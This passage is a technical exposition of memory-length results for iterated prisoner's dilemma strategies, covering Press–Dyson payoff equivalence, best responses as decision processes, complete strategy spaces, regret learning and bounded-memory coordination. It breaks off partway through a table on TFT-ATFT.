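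In the prisoner's dilemma, a memory-one strategy can enforce extortionate, generous and equalizer relations at the lowest discount factor at which any strategy can. For example, the factor-3 extortioner with (1, 0, 7/9, 0) works at exactly that minimum, 9/13.

Dimou and McAvoy prove that in games with additive payoffs, if any strategy can enforce a linear payoff relation, then a reactive strategy, which uses only the opponent's last move, can enforce it too. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a player can extort with χ = 3 by cooperating after 60% of the opponent's cooperative moves and never after a defection. If the opponent cooperates in a share y of rounds, the player averages 3y − 0.6y = 2.4y, which is three times the opponent's average of 1.8y − y = 0.8y.

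With discounting, the extortioner must reciprocate with a higher probability, 0.6/δ, to make up for doing so one round late. At δ = 0.6 this probability reaches 1, and the strategy becomes TFT with an opening defection. So in short matches, a player who seems only to return what they receive can be an extortioner, because the match may end before they reciprocate.

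## Proofs about memory: why looking further back gains nothing against a known one-round strategy

The determinant formula behind zero-determinant strategies covers only opponents who also remember one round. Press and Dyson proved a second theorem to show that a longer memory doesn't help an opponent against such a strategy. The theorem applies to every memory-one strategy, so a researcher looking for the best response to TFT or WSLS can ignore strategies that remember more than one round.

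### What the theorem claims

Suppose player 1 uses a fixed memory-one strategy, and player 2 uses any strategy, perhaps one based on the last 1,000 rounds. Then player 2 could use some memory-one strategy instead without changing either player's payoff.

Player 2 therefore can't earn more with a long memory than with the best memory-one strategy. Because player 1's payoff also stays the same, a long memory doesn't help player 2 outscore or harm player 1 either. *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* (2019) uses this result to find every pair of payoffs possible against a memory-one strategy by considering only memory-one opponents.

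For example, suppose player 1 uses GTFT and forgives a third of defections, while player 2 repeats the cycle cooperate, cooperate, defect. Player 2 must remember two rounds to do this, because it defects only after cooperating twice in a row. The table shows how often each situation occurs.

| Player 2's last move | Player 1's last move | Share of rounds | Player 2's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
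| First cooperation | Cooperate | 1/9 | Cooperate |
| First cooperation | Defect | 2/9 | Cooperate |
| Second cooperation | Cooperate | 3/9 | Defect |
| Defection | Cooperate | 3/9 | Cooperate |

Mutual cooperation occurs in 4/9 of rounds, and player 2 cooperates again after a quarter of those. In the memory-one replacement, player 2 therefore cooperates with probability 1/4 after mutual cooperation and always cooperates after only one player defects. Mutual defection never occurs, so player 2's response to it doesn't matter. With the usual payoffs, player 2 averages 3 and player 1 averages 2.44 under both the original strategy and the replacement.

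The replacement matches the original strategy only on average. With the replacement, player 2 sometimes defects after cooperating once and sometimes after cooperating many times in a row. The replacement also depends on player 1's strategy. If player 1 forgave half of all defections, player 2 would have to cooperate with probability 1/3 after mutual cooperation.

### The averaging argument

Let L be the outcome of the last round and E everything that happened before it. Player 1 sees only L, while player 2 sees both. Let a1 and a2 be the two players' next moves. Press and Dyson calculate how often each pair of moves occurs, averaged over all the histories that arise in the match:

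1. P(a1, a2) = Σ P(a1, a2 | L, E) · P(L, E), summed over every L and E
2. = Σ P(a1 | L) · P(a2 | L, E) · P(L, E)
3. = Σ over L of P(a1 | L) · [Σ over E of P(a2 | L, E) · P(E | L)] · P(L)
4. = Σ over L of P(a1 | L) · [Σ over E of P(a2, E | L)] · P(L)
5. = Σ over L of P(a1 | L) · P(a2 | L) · P(L)

Line 1 is the definition of an average. Line 2 holds because the players choose their moves independently given the history, and player 1 ignores E. In line 3, we write P(L, E) as P(E | L) · P(L) and move player 1's probability outside the inner sum because it doesn't depend on E. Line 4 combines the two terms in the brackets. In line 5, summing over every possible E removes E.

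This leaves player 2 with P(a2 | L), the probability of each move after each of the four outcomes, which is a memory-one strategy. Each probability is an average over the longer histories that end in that outcome, weighted by how often each one occurred. The 1/4 in the example is one such average.

Each round's outcome becomes the last outcome L for the next round, so over a long match P(a1, a2) and P(L) give the same shares of the four outcomes. Line 5 therefore means that these shares form a stationary distribution for player 1's strategy and the replacement. If there is only one stationary distribution, the replacement leaves both players' payoffs unchanged.

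If play can settle into more than one long-run pattern, the opening move matters too. Suppose player 2 faces tit-for-tat and alternates between blocks of cooperation and blocks of defection, with each block one round longer than the one before. Switches become very rare, and the match approaches half mutual cooperation and half mutual defection. The one-round strategy that matches player 2's average behavior after each outcome repeats the last move after both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so it never switches. To get the same expected payoffs with this strategy, player 2 must toss a fair coin to choose the opening move and then repeat that move in every round.

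A long-run average may not exist when player 2 has an unlimited memory. For example, player 2 could cooperate once, defect twice, cooperate four times, and so on, doubling the length of each block. The fraction of rounds in which player 2 has cooperated then swings between one third and two thirds forever. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* handles such cases by considering each value to which the averages keep returning. Discounted payoffs avoid the problem because they always add up to a definite total.

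Press and Dyson explain the result from player 1's point of view. If player 2 cooperates after some mutual cooperations and defects after others, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 is responding to an event 50 rounds ago or tossing a coin. Player 2's older memories therefore work like a random number generator, and player 2 could use an actual one instead.

Player 2 also gains nothing by switching strategies quickly. Each row of the transition matrix contains only one of player 2's four probabilities, and the entries are linear in it. If player 2 varies that probability from round to round, the long-run shares are the same as if player 2 had always used the average probability. Press and Dyson use this to show that an opponent can't evade a zero-determinant strategy even by changing strategy after every move.

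The theorem does not give player 2 a way to find the replacement in advance. The weights in the average come from histories that the long-memory strategy produces, so player 2 has to play or simulate the match to calculate them. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) also notes that the equivalence holds after the fact, because player 2 doesn't know before the game which outcomes to average over.

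### The opponent's decision problem

A different proof starts from player 2's best response. Once player 1's strategy is fixed, player 2 faces a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice in which the current state and action determine the chances of what happens next. The states are the four possible outcomes of the last round, and in each state player 2 chooses between cooperating and defecting.

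Let p(s) be player 1's probability of cooperating in state s, and let W(s) be the most player 2 can earn from then on, as a discounted average per round. With player 1's move written first in each outcome, W(s) is the larger of

- p(s)·[(1 − δ)R + δW(CC)] + (1 − p(s))·[(1 − δ)S + δW(DC)] for cooperating, and
- p(s)·[(1 − δ)T + δW(CD)] + (1 − p(s))·[(1 − δ)P + δW(DD)] for defecting.

Neither expression depends on anything before the last round, so if defecting is better after CC in round 10, it's also better after CC in round 500. Randomising can't help, because a weighted average of the two expressions is never more than the larger one. Player 2 therefore has a best response that assigns one move to each of the four outcomes, and there are only 16 such rules.

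The proof in *Should I Remember More Than You?* (Levínský, Neyman and Zelený, 2020) uses two older theorems about decision processes. Derman's theorem (1965) guarantees a deterministic best rule for each discount factor. Blackwell's theorem (1962) shows that, with finitely many states and actions, a single deterministic rule is best both for all discount factors above some level and for long-run averages.

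In a long enough finite match, Blackwell's rule also comes within any chosen margin of the best possible average. Against TFT, for instance, a player who knows the match lasts 100 rounds can gain 2 points by defecting in the last one. That requires counting rounds, but it adds only 0.02 to the average.

A reactive player 1 chooses each move based only on player 2's last move. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that in this case player 2 can replace any strategy with one that depends only on player 2's own past moves, again without changing either payoff. The problem then needs only two states, one for each move player 2 could have made last. In the example with GTFT, player 2 could cooperate with probability 1/2 after cooperating and always cooperate after defecting.

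Apart from Repeat, which amounts to ALLC or ALLD, there are only three deterministic rules of this kind: ALLC, ALLD and the alternator, which always switches moves. Against a GTFT player who forgives 40% of defections, with the usual payoffs, ALLC earns 3, ALLD earns 2.6 and the alternator earns

(0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0 + 5)/2 = 3.1.

No strategy, however many rounds it remembers, does better against player 1 than the alternator. The rule that defects only after mutual cooperation earns less, 3.08, because after player 1 retaliates it cooperates once more before defecting, while the alternator defects at once.

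Wang and Lin use algebra to reach the same conclusion about deterministic rules. When all four of player 1's probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, and player 2 raises one of their own from 0 to 1 while keeping the other three fixed, player 2's payoff either never falls or never rises. Player 2 can therefore move each probability to 0 or 1 in turn without lowering their payoff.

Some of the resulting rules always earn the same payoff against such an opponent. ALLD, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) are equivalent because a player using any of them eventually defects forever. ALLC is equivalent to (1, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0) because all three eventually lead to the player always cooperating. Without Repeat, that leaves 11 payoffs to compare.

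Wang and Lin also show that always defecting (ALLD) is a best response if player 1 is never more likely to cooperate after a better outcome for themselves than after a worse one. This includes any player 1 who cooperates with the same probability in every round.

The decision problem also simplifies the search for equilibria. To check whether a memory-one strategy is a best response to itself, we only need to compare its payoff against itself with the payoffs that the 16 deterministic memory-one rules earn against it, because no strategy with a longer memory can earn more than the best of these rules.

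### Exploitation without a long memory

The theorem implies that if any opponent can exploit a memory-one player, an opponent who remembers only one round can do so just as well, and sometimes the opponent needs no memory at all. It doesn't show that memory-one players are safe from exploitation.

In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 per round. Suppose player 1 always cooperates after the other player cooperates and forgives a defection with probability 0.85. An ALLD opponent then receives 3 in 85% of rounds and averages 2.55. Player 1 loses 1 in those rounds and receives nothing, averaging −0.85.

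No strategy can earn more than 2.55 here, because player 1 forgives more than 1 − c/b = 2/3 of defections, and ALLD is a best response to a reactive player who does that.

WSLS has a different weakness. Against ALLD, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so in a donation game ALLD averages b/2 per round. This is more than the b − c each player gets from mutual cooperation whenever b < 2c.

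With b = 3 and c = 2, ALLD averages 1.5 per round against WSLS, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation, and the WSLS player averages −1. Looking further back can't raise the 1.5. When the WSLS player is about to cooperate, the opponent can cooperate for a payoff of 1 and stay in the same position, or defect for 3. After defecting, the opponent has to defect again, for a payoff of 0, before the WSLS player cooperates again. Cooperating in that round would give the opponent −2 and keep the WSLS player defecting.

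### Which summaries of history are enough

Press and Dyson's argument works for any memory length, so a player who faces a memory-n strategy needs to remember at most n rounds. Levínský and colleagues consider the more general case where player 1 bases every move on some summary of the whole history, and ask when player 2 can find a best response using the same summary.

A player's summary of past play must be recursive, meaning the player can update it from its old value and the latest outcome alone. The last three outcomes form a recursive summary, because the player drops the oldest and adds the newest. "Has anyone ever defected?" is also recursive, although the answer depends on the entire history. The answer is "no" only if it was "no" before the latest round and both players cooperated in that round.

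The number of times the opponent defected in the last two rounds is not recursive. Suppose the count is one and the opponent then cooperates. The count falls to zero if the defection was in the older round, but stays at one if it was in the newer round. The new count therefore can't be worked out from the old count and the opponent's latest move alone.

Levínský and colleagues construct a game in which a summary that isn't recursive leaves player 2 worse off. Player 2 earns 1 whenever player 1 helps, which can happen only in rounds two and four. Player 1 helps in round two if player 2 chose A in round one, and in round four if player 2 chose B in round three. But the summary has the same value before rounds one and three, so a player 2 who relies on it can't plan to choose A in round one and B in round three.

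With δ = 0.9, player 2 does best with the summary by choosing A both times, which earns a discounted total of 0.9. A player who can tell the two rounds apart earns 0.9 + 0.9³ ≈ 1.63.

If the summary is recursive, player 2 has a deterministic best response that depends only on the summary. The proof uses the same decision problem as before, with the values of the summary as states instead of the four outcomes. The summary must be recursive so that player 2's current state and move determine the chances of reaching each next state.

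The theorem covers many kinds of limited players. Some automaton with k states is a best response to any finite automaton with k internal states, even one that randomises its moves. Abreu and Rubinstein proved this for deterministic automata in 1988. The theorem also covers players whose memory changes in length, as long as it never grows by more than one round at a time. A player who remembers three rounds now can remember four in the next round but not five, because they have already forgotten the fifth.

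### Complete sets of strategies

Researchers who simulate evolution usually give players a limited set of strategies. A strategy may then look stable only because the set excludes the strategies that would beat it. *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues, 2026) defines two properties that guard against this.

A set is best-reply-complete if every strategy in it has a best response that is also in the set. It is payoff-complete if, whenever one player uses a strategy from the set, the other can replace any strategy with one from the set without changing either player's payoff. Payoff-completeness matters in evolution because a mutant can spread by doing better than the strategy it replaces, even if it isn't a best response.

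LaPorte and colleagues prove that replacement strategies exist for any recursive summary based on a fixed number of recent rounds, at any discount factor between 0 and 1. This extends Press and Dyson's theorem to discounted games. The same replacement works for every payoff table because it preserves the discounted frequency of each outcome. It may have to change if player 2 switches strategies partway through a match, whereas a best response can remain best after every history.

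In one of their examples, player 1 summarizes the last round by the number of players who cooperated, which is less information than the full outcome. Player 1 cooperates with probability 1 after two cooperations, 1/4 after one and 0 after none. Player 2 cooperates with probability 3/4 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after mutual defection, 1 if only player 2 defected and 1/4 if only player 1 defected.

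Over a long match, rounds in which only player 1 defects are three times as common as those in which only player 2 does. Player 2 can therefore stop distinguishing between them and cooperate after both with probability

(1 × 1 + 3 × 1/4)/4 = 7/16.

With the usual payoffs, player 1 averages 2.59 and player 2 averages 1.49 both before and after the change.

This theorem can be used to prove a set complete only if the summary also treats the two players symmetrically. The full outcome of the last round does, so the memory-one strategies are complete in both senses. A summary of the opponent's last n moves is not symmetric, because player 1's opponent is player 2. When player 1 reacts to those moves, the theorem therefore gives player 2 a replacement that depends on player 2's own moves, which is a self-reactive strategy rather than a reactive one. Reactive and self-reactive strategies are complete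 together, but reactive strategies alone may not be.

LaPorte and colleagues illustrate the danger with a reactive-2 strategy, again with b = 3 and c = 1. It always cooperates if the opponent cooperated in both of the last two rounds, cooperates with probability 0.85 if the opponent cooperated in one of them, and defects if the opponent cooperated in neither, which gives the vector (1, 0.85, 0.85, 0). Against a copy of itself, the strategy earns 2, and no other reactive-2 strategy earns more against it. In a simulation limited to reactive-2 strategies, this strategy could easily appear to be a stable, cooperative outcome.

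The player, however, always remembers exactly one cooperation from an alternator. The alternator receives 3 with probability 0.85 in every round and loses 1 in every second round, so it averages 2.55 − 0.5 = 2.05, while the player averages 0.65. The player's strategy fails the partner condition for two rounds of memory, which limits the average of the two middle probabilities to 5/6, or about 0.83.

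The alternator is simpler than a reactive-2 strategy because it uses only its own last move. But a reactive player ignores its own moves. It can't infer them from the opponent's moves either, because this opponent cooperates with the same probability in every round against an alternator. So a set of strategies with longer memory can leave out a successful strategy with shorter memory.

Whether a set is complete can also depend on the payoffs. Reactive strategies with one round of memory are payoff-complete in the donation game, where payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates. A player can cooperate at any overall rate by using that rate as the probability of cooperating in every round. LaPorte and colleagues show that the same set is incomplete in a snowdrift game, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate.

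Only 78,721 of the about ten billion ways to group the 16 possible two-round histories give a recursive summary. All 15 ways to group the outcomes of a single round do. Adding enough detail makes any summary recursive, and therefore extends any of these sets to a complete one.

The choice of strategies can still affect a simulation when the set is complete. Any payoff that a memory-two mutant can get against a memory-one player, some memory-one mutant can also get, but random mutation may produce that payoff much more often in one set than in the other. LaPorte and colleagues therefore recommend testing different ways of generating mutants even when the set is complete.

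### When less memory is enough

In some games, player 2 can remember even less than player 1 and still play a best response. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025) prove this in *Can I afford to remember less than you?* for games with additive payoffs, such as the donation game. If player 1 responds to player 2's last n moves, player 2 has a deterministic best response that depends only on player 2's own last n − 1 moves.

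The reactive-2 strategy (1, 0.85, 0.85, 0) shows how the proof works. Suppose player 2 repeats CCD. This requires two rounds of memory, because player 2 sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects after a cooperation. The cycle contains three histories:

| Player 2's last two moves | Next move in CCD | Next move after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| CC | D | C |
| DC | C | D |
| CD | C | C |

Swapping the moves after CC and DC splits the cycle in two. A player who has just cooperated twice now cooperates forever, and a player whose last two moves were DC now alternates. Together, the two shorter cycles contain the same three histories and the same two cooperations as before. In an additive game, nothing else affects the payoff. Repeating CCD therefore earns a weighted average of the two shorter cycles:

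1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 2.05 = 2.03.

An average can't exceed both of its parts, so one of the shorter cycles does at least as well as CCD. Player 2 can repeat this step until each choice depends only on the last n − 1 moves. For n = 3, this leaves 16 rules to check instead of 256. For n = 1, it leaves only ALLC and ALLD, so Player 2 needs no memory.

The result fails for payoffs that aren't additive, including the usual ones. Against the GTFT player who forgives 40% of defections, splitting the alternator's cycle gives ALLC, which earns 3, and ALLD, which earns 2.6. Their average is 2.8, but the alternator earns 3.1, more than either. With these payoffs, the timing of defections matters as well as their number. Lesigang and colleagues note that the result also fails if player 1 responds to both players' past moves, even with additive payoffs.

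### The assumptions behind the proof

The theorem for one round of memory rests on four assumptions, each of which has a specific role in the argument.

- Player 1's strategy is fixed. The probability P(a1 | L) must stay the same throughout the match. A player who adjusts it in response to the opponent's long-run behaviour is using more than one round of memory.
- Player 2 knows that strategy. The replacement exists either way, but player 2 can't work out a best response without knowing the four probabilities, and earlier rounds can help to reveal them.
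- Player 1 randomises afresh each round. If player 1 instead drew a rule before the match and kept to it, earlier moves would help to predict the next one, and line 2 of the averaging argument would fail.
- There are two players, and player 2 can tailor the strategy to this one opponent. Wang and Lin give an example of a tournament in which a player who must use one strategy against everyone does best by randomising.

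The last assumption is partly for convenience. Levínský and colleagues extend their result to games with more players by treating all the others as a single opponent with a fixed strategy. The theorem also allows for mistakes if they occur independently in each round, because the mistakes only change player 1's four probabilities.

The theorem applies only to matches in which at least one player remembers only one round. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) points out that a long-memory strategy's payoff against a copy of itself may still depend on how many rounds it remembers.

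## Cases outside that proof: when a longer memory does pay

A longer memory gains nothing against a known, fixed memory-one strategy. But players often don't know which strategy they face, and remembering earlier rounds can then help them identify it, although one round of memory is sometimes enough.

### When the last round stores the answer

Suppose the opponent uses either ALLC or TFT, and the player doesn't know which. The best response to ALLC is to defect forever, which earns 5 a round, while the most anyone can average against TFT is 3. A player who opens with defection and then uses (1, 1, 0, 1) achieves the maximum against either opponent. The table gives the player's payoff and the outcome of each round, with the player's move first.

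| Round | Against ALLC | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DC, 5 | DC, 5 |
| 2 | DC, 5 | DD, 1 |
| 3 | DC, 5 | CD, 0 |
| 4 onwards | DC, 5 | CC, 3 |

The opening defection works as a test. From round 2 on, no outcome occurs in both matches, so the player can always tell from the last outcome which opponent it is facing. The test loses the player 3 points against TFT, which doesn't affect the long-run average.

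This rule fails if the opponent might also use ALLD. Against ALLD, the player cooperates after DD and then after every CD, which earns 0 a round. No other deterministic memory-one rule gets the best payoff from all three opponents either. To earn 5 a round from ALLC and 3 from TFT, the player must open with defection, defect after DC and cooperate after CC. The match with TFT then reaches DD, and the player can return to cooperation only by cooperating after both DD and CD, the same responses that earn 0 a round against ALLD.

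A player who remembers two rounds can open with two defections. The outcomes are DC twice against ALLC, DD twice against ALLD, and DC then DD against TFT. The player then keeps defecting against ALLC and ALLD, and cooperates with TFT from then on.

A player can randomise instead of remembering a second round, but then takes much longer to reach mutual cooperation with TFT. A player who opens with defection and uses (1, 0.5, 0, 0.01) earns 5 per round against ALLC, 0.98 against ALLD and eventually 3 against TFT, but reaching mutual cooperation with TFT takes about 200 rounds on average.

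### When the opponent's replies are noisy

A player who remembers only one round can identify an opponent's type less reliably if opponents sometimes act at random. Suppose half of all opponents are unconditional and cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever the player does. The other half are responsive and cooperate with probability 0.9 after the player cooperates and 0.1 after the player defects.

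Against an unconditional opponent, defecting earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 a round and cooperating earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the player should always defect. Against a responsive opponent, always cooperating earns 2.7, always defecting earns 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, and alternating earns (0.3 + 4.6)/2 = 2.45. Because the opponent reacts only to the player's last move, no other reply beats the best of these three. A player who learns the opponent's type therefore averages (4.6 + 2.7)/2 = 3.65 in the long run.

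The rule (1, 1, 0, 1) now earns only 2.7 against either type. Eventually an unconditional opponent defects by chance, which produces DD, and the player then cooperates in every later round.

The best of the 16 deterministic memory-one rules is (0, 1, 0, 1), in which the player does the opposite of the opponent's last move. Against an unconditional opponent, the player cooperates in 10% of rounds and earns 0.1 × 2.7 + 0.9 × 4.6 = 4.41. Against a responsive opponent, the outcomes follow this transition matrix.

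| Last outcome | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| CD | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| DC | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| DD | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Every column adds up to 1, as it does for two TFT players who make mistakes, so the four outcomes are equally common and the player again earns 2.25. The average over both types is (4.41 + 2.25)/2 = 3.33. The next best rule, (0, 0, 0, 1), averages 3.26, ALLD averages 3 and TFT averages 2.57. Randomising a little by changing any of the four probabilities in (0, 1, 0, 1) lowers its average.

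A longer memory helps in this case. Suppose the player defects until both players have defected several times in a row, cooperates for a fixed number of rounds, and then starts again. The table compares two versions of this rule with the best deterministic memory-one rule.

| Player | Against unconditional | Against responsive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers 1 round: (0, 1, 0, 1) | 4.41 | 2.25 | 3.33 |
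| Remembers 10 rounds: after two DDs, cooperates for 10 | 4.44 | 2.44 | 3.44 |
| Remembers 50 rounds: after three DDs, cooperates for 50 | 4.52 | 2.60 | 3.56 |
| Learns the type | 4.60 | 2.70 | 3.65 |

With the 10-round version, an unconditional opponent takes 110 rounds on average to produce two DDs in a row by chance. The player then cooperates for 10 rounds, so the average per round is (110 × 4.6 + 10 × 2.7)/120 = 4.44. A responsive opponent usually produces two DDs in a row within three or four rounds, so the player spends most of the match cooperating.

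Remembering more rounds brings the average closer to 3.65, but no fixed number reaches it, because either type can produce any sequence of replies by chance. Instead of the whole history, the player only needs to remember the number of defections the opponent answered with cooperation minus the number answered with defection. Each reply to a defection is nine times as likely from one type as from the other, while replies to cooperation don't help distinguish the types, since both then cooperate 90% of the time. After five replies to defection, the sign of this difference identifies the type correctly 99.1% of the time.

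The player can update the count after every round, but the count can grow without limit, so a memory of any fixed number of rounds cannot hold it. A player who has settled on cooperation also stops learning. To correct an early misjudgement, the player has to defect again at longer and longer intervals.

### How hard the exact best response is

An opponent whose type is drawn before the match and then kept is using a mixed strategy, as defined earlier. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2026) studies best responses to such opponents in stochastic games, where payoffs can also depend on a state that changes during play.

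Zhu and Lin show that responding to an opponent whose strategy is uncertain is generally a different problem from responding to the average of the possible strategies. In the noisy example, the averaged opponent cooperates with probability 0.9 after cooperation and 0.5 after defection. The best response to that average is to alternate, which earns 3.05, while a player who learns the opponent's type can earn 3.65. In a plain repeated game, averaging makes no difference if both players ignore the past, but it can matter if either of them remembers anything.

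The exact problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, because the player sees the recent rounds but not the rest of the current state, which is the opponent's type. Since the type never changes, it belongs to a narrower class called contextual Markov decision processes. Zhu and Lin prove that any problem in this class can also be turned into one of finding a best response to a mixed strategy, so the two kinds of problem are equally hard.

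No algorithm can exactly solve every partially observable problem with an infinite horizon. Researchers generally expect contextual problems of this kind to be about as hard, but nobody has proved it, so Zhu and Lin conclude only that the best response may not be computable. The full version of their paper, Zhu and Lin (2025), compares this with an older result that some strategies a computer program can carry out have no best response that a program can carry out. If the conjecture holds, an opponent could create the same difficulty by mixing a few strategies with short memories.

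The proof that the problems are equally hard uses games with several states, so it doesn't show that the plain repeated prisoner's dilemma is hard. The difficulty also applies only to exact solutions. With discounting, distant rounds count for little, so a player can come as close as they like to the best payoff by planning a finite number of rounds ahead.

Zhu and Lin point out that a best response with a fixed memory also exists if the opponent draws a new strategy every round.

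### One rule for several opponents

In a tournament, a player may have to use the same rule against everyone. Wang and Lin give an example with ten opponents, nine using (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and one using (0.4, 0.8, 0.2, 0.6). The best response is ALLC against the nine and ALLD against the tenth. They found that TFT is the best deterministic memory-one rule here, but the randomised rule (1, 0.9, 0, 0.1) does better.

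| Player's rule | Against the nine | Against the tenth | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| ALLD | 1.67 | 4.00 | 1.90 |
| TFT | 1.87 | 2.21 | 1.90 |
| (1, 0.9, 0, 0.1) | 1.89 | 3.12 | 2.02 |
| ALLC or ALLD, after learning which opponent it is | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.20 |

A player using (1, 0.9, 0, 0.1) mostly repeats their own last move, so that move roughly records how the match has gone. Once they defect, they keep defecting for as long as the opponent cooperates, and the tenth opponent cooperates with a defecting player much more often than the other nine do. This strategy gains 0.12 over TFT, but a player who identified each opponent from a longer record would gain 0.30.

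Wang and Lin's theorem that a deterministic best response always exists therefore doesn't apply to tournaments. Wang and Lin leave open how to compute the best single rule for any given tournament.

### Learning an unknown strategy

So far the player has known which strategies were possible. A player who knows nothing about the opponent has to estimate how it responds. The player can judge the result by regret, the payoff lost compared with some alternative.

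A player's regret depends on the alternative used for comparison. External regret compares the player's payoff with what a fixed move would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. A player who always cooperates with TFT earns 3 a round and has an external regret of 2 a round, because defecting against those same moves would have earned 5. But TFT would have answered defection with defection. Policy regret takes the opponent's reactions into account, and by that measure the player has lost nothing in the long run, since ALLD averages only 1 a round against TFT.

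*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) describes an earlier method for keeping policy regret low against an opponent who remembers m rounds. The learner repeats each move for a block of more than m rounds, which gives the opponent's response time to settle. It then compares whole blocks instead of single rounds, and its average regret shrinks towards zero. Against some opponents with unlimited memory, no learning method achieves this. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (2011) also treats each block as one round of a larger game, which works because earlier blocks have a limited effect.

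A learner who doesn't know how much the opponent remembers may miss the pattern in the opponent's play by assuming too short a memory, but assuming too long a memory creates many more situations to learn about. Masoumian and Wright (2024), in *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization*, give an algorithm that tries several memory lengths and drops any length whose results fall too far behind those of a longer one. They measure its regret against the best long-run response, not just the best fixed move.

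Their bound on total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the learner has to play about four times as many rounds to halve its average regret. The bound also grows exponentially with the opponent's memory. With two moves per player, each extra round the opponent remembers multiplies it by about eight. Masoumian and Wright prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable, but their proof gives the opponent at least three moves to choose from, so it doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma.

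The guarantee also requires that the learner can recover from mistakes, which rules out opponents such as the grim trigger. Suppose the opponent uses either ALLC or the grim trigger, with equal probability. The two behave identically until the player defects. A player who knew the type would defect only against ALLC and average (5 + 3)/2 = 4. A player who has to test the opponent by defecting earns 5 from ALLC but only 1 from the grim trigger, an average of 3, the same as cooperating without testing. If the grim trigger is more likely, testing lowers the expected payoff. Remembering more rounds can't help, because the player can learn the type only by defecting, which gains nothing on average.

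*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) proposes a measure of regret that allows for such mistakes. It compares the learner's payoff with the payoff an expert strategy could still guarantee after the worst possible opening. If even the expert couldn't recover from an early defection, the measure doesn't count the resulting loss against the learner. This makes the comparison fairer, but the learner still loses the cooperation.

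An opponent may also change strategy during the match. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) covers opponents who change slowly. Under certain conditions, it approximates strategies with unlimited memory with ones that use only the last M rounds, and treats those M rounds as the state of the game.

### Secret coordination among three or more players

With three players, a short memory can be a weakness even if everyone knows which strategies the others might use. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) illustrates this with a version of matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 3 loses 1 if all three coins match and nothing otherwise, and the other two want player 3 to lose.

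If players 1 and 2 toss their coins independently, player 3 loses in a quarter of rounds whichever side player 3 shows, for an average of −1/4. If players 1 and 2 could show the same randomly chosen side each round, player 3 would lose half the time and average −1/2. When everyone remembers the whole history, players 1 and 2 can't coordinate this way without player 3 being able to predict their moves, so player 3 can guarantee an average of at least −1/4.

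Players 1 and 2 can share a secret if they remember further back than player 3. They can toss independent coins in one round and use the results many rounds later to decide which side to show together. By then player 3 has forgotten the tosses, so the coordinated moves look random. Mailath and Olszewski note that players with long memories can use this hidden coordination to push an opponent with a shorter memory below the payoff that opponent could normally guarantee.

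This can happen even when player 3 doesn't have the shorter memory. In Bavly and Peretz's setting, each player draws a deterministic rule before the match and keeps it. If players 1 and 2 remember k rounds, they can repeat a sequence of 2k coordinated moves that looks random to anyone who remembers fewer than 2k rounds. However, player 3 can also store information about the past in their own choices of heads or tails, which the other two can see and use to coordinate. This makes it difficult to calculate the exact payoff that player 3 can guarantee.

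Bavly and Peretz prove that the amount of coordination per round is at most proportional to k/m, where m is the number of rounds player 3 remembers. This bound and earlier results by Lehrer and Peretz together imply the following for long memories.

| Player 3's memory compared with the others' | What player 3 can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Much shorter | Can fall below −1/4 |
| Similar, or longer by a fixed multiple | Can fall below −1/4 in some games of this kind |
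| More than any fixed multiple, but less than exponentially longer | About −1/4 |
| Exponentially longer | 0, because player 3 can predict the others' moves |

The theorem may offer little protection unless the ratio of memory lengths is very large. In this game, if player 3 remembers 10,000 times as many rounds as the others, the theorem limits player 3's extra loss to about 0.03 a round.

None of this makes a player with a short memory more vulnerable in the prisoner's dilemma. A player can guarantee at least P by always defecting, which doesn't require memory or predicting the other player's moves. The same holds in larger groups as long as one player's cooperation never harms another, because the worst the others can do to a defector is defect too. Concealed coordination matters in games like matching pennies, where players protect themselves by being unpredictable and by predicting others.

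### Being a partner and a rival despite mistakes

A player may want more than the highest payoff against one opponent. For example, they may want to use a friendly rival, a strategy that is both a partner and a rival. When players make rare mistakes, no strategy that remembers only one round can be both.

Suppose two players have been cooperating and player 2 defects. Player 1 should help restore cooperation if the defection was a mistake and retaliate if it was deliberate. But players who remember only one round can't tell whether the defection broke a period of cooperation or punished an earlier defection. With two rounds of memory, player 2 can recognise their own mistake and make up for it, so player 1 doesn't have to forgive unconditionally.

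Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, searched all 65,536 deterministic rules with two rounds of memory for those that restore cooperation after rare mistakes, never fall behind an opponent repeatedly, and earn more than ALLC when playing against it. The third requirement prevents ALLC players from spreading unnoticed and opening the way for defectors. Four rules passed, and they differ only in how they respond after both players defect at the same time.

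The rule Yi and colleagues selected is called TFT-ATFT. A player normally uses TFT. After defecting by mistake, the player switches to anti-tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of the opponent's last move. The player returns to TFT once cooperation resumes or if the opponent defects alone twice in a row. The table shows how two such players recover when player 2 makes a mistake.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
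|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | 0 and 5 |
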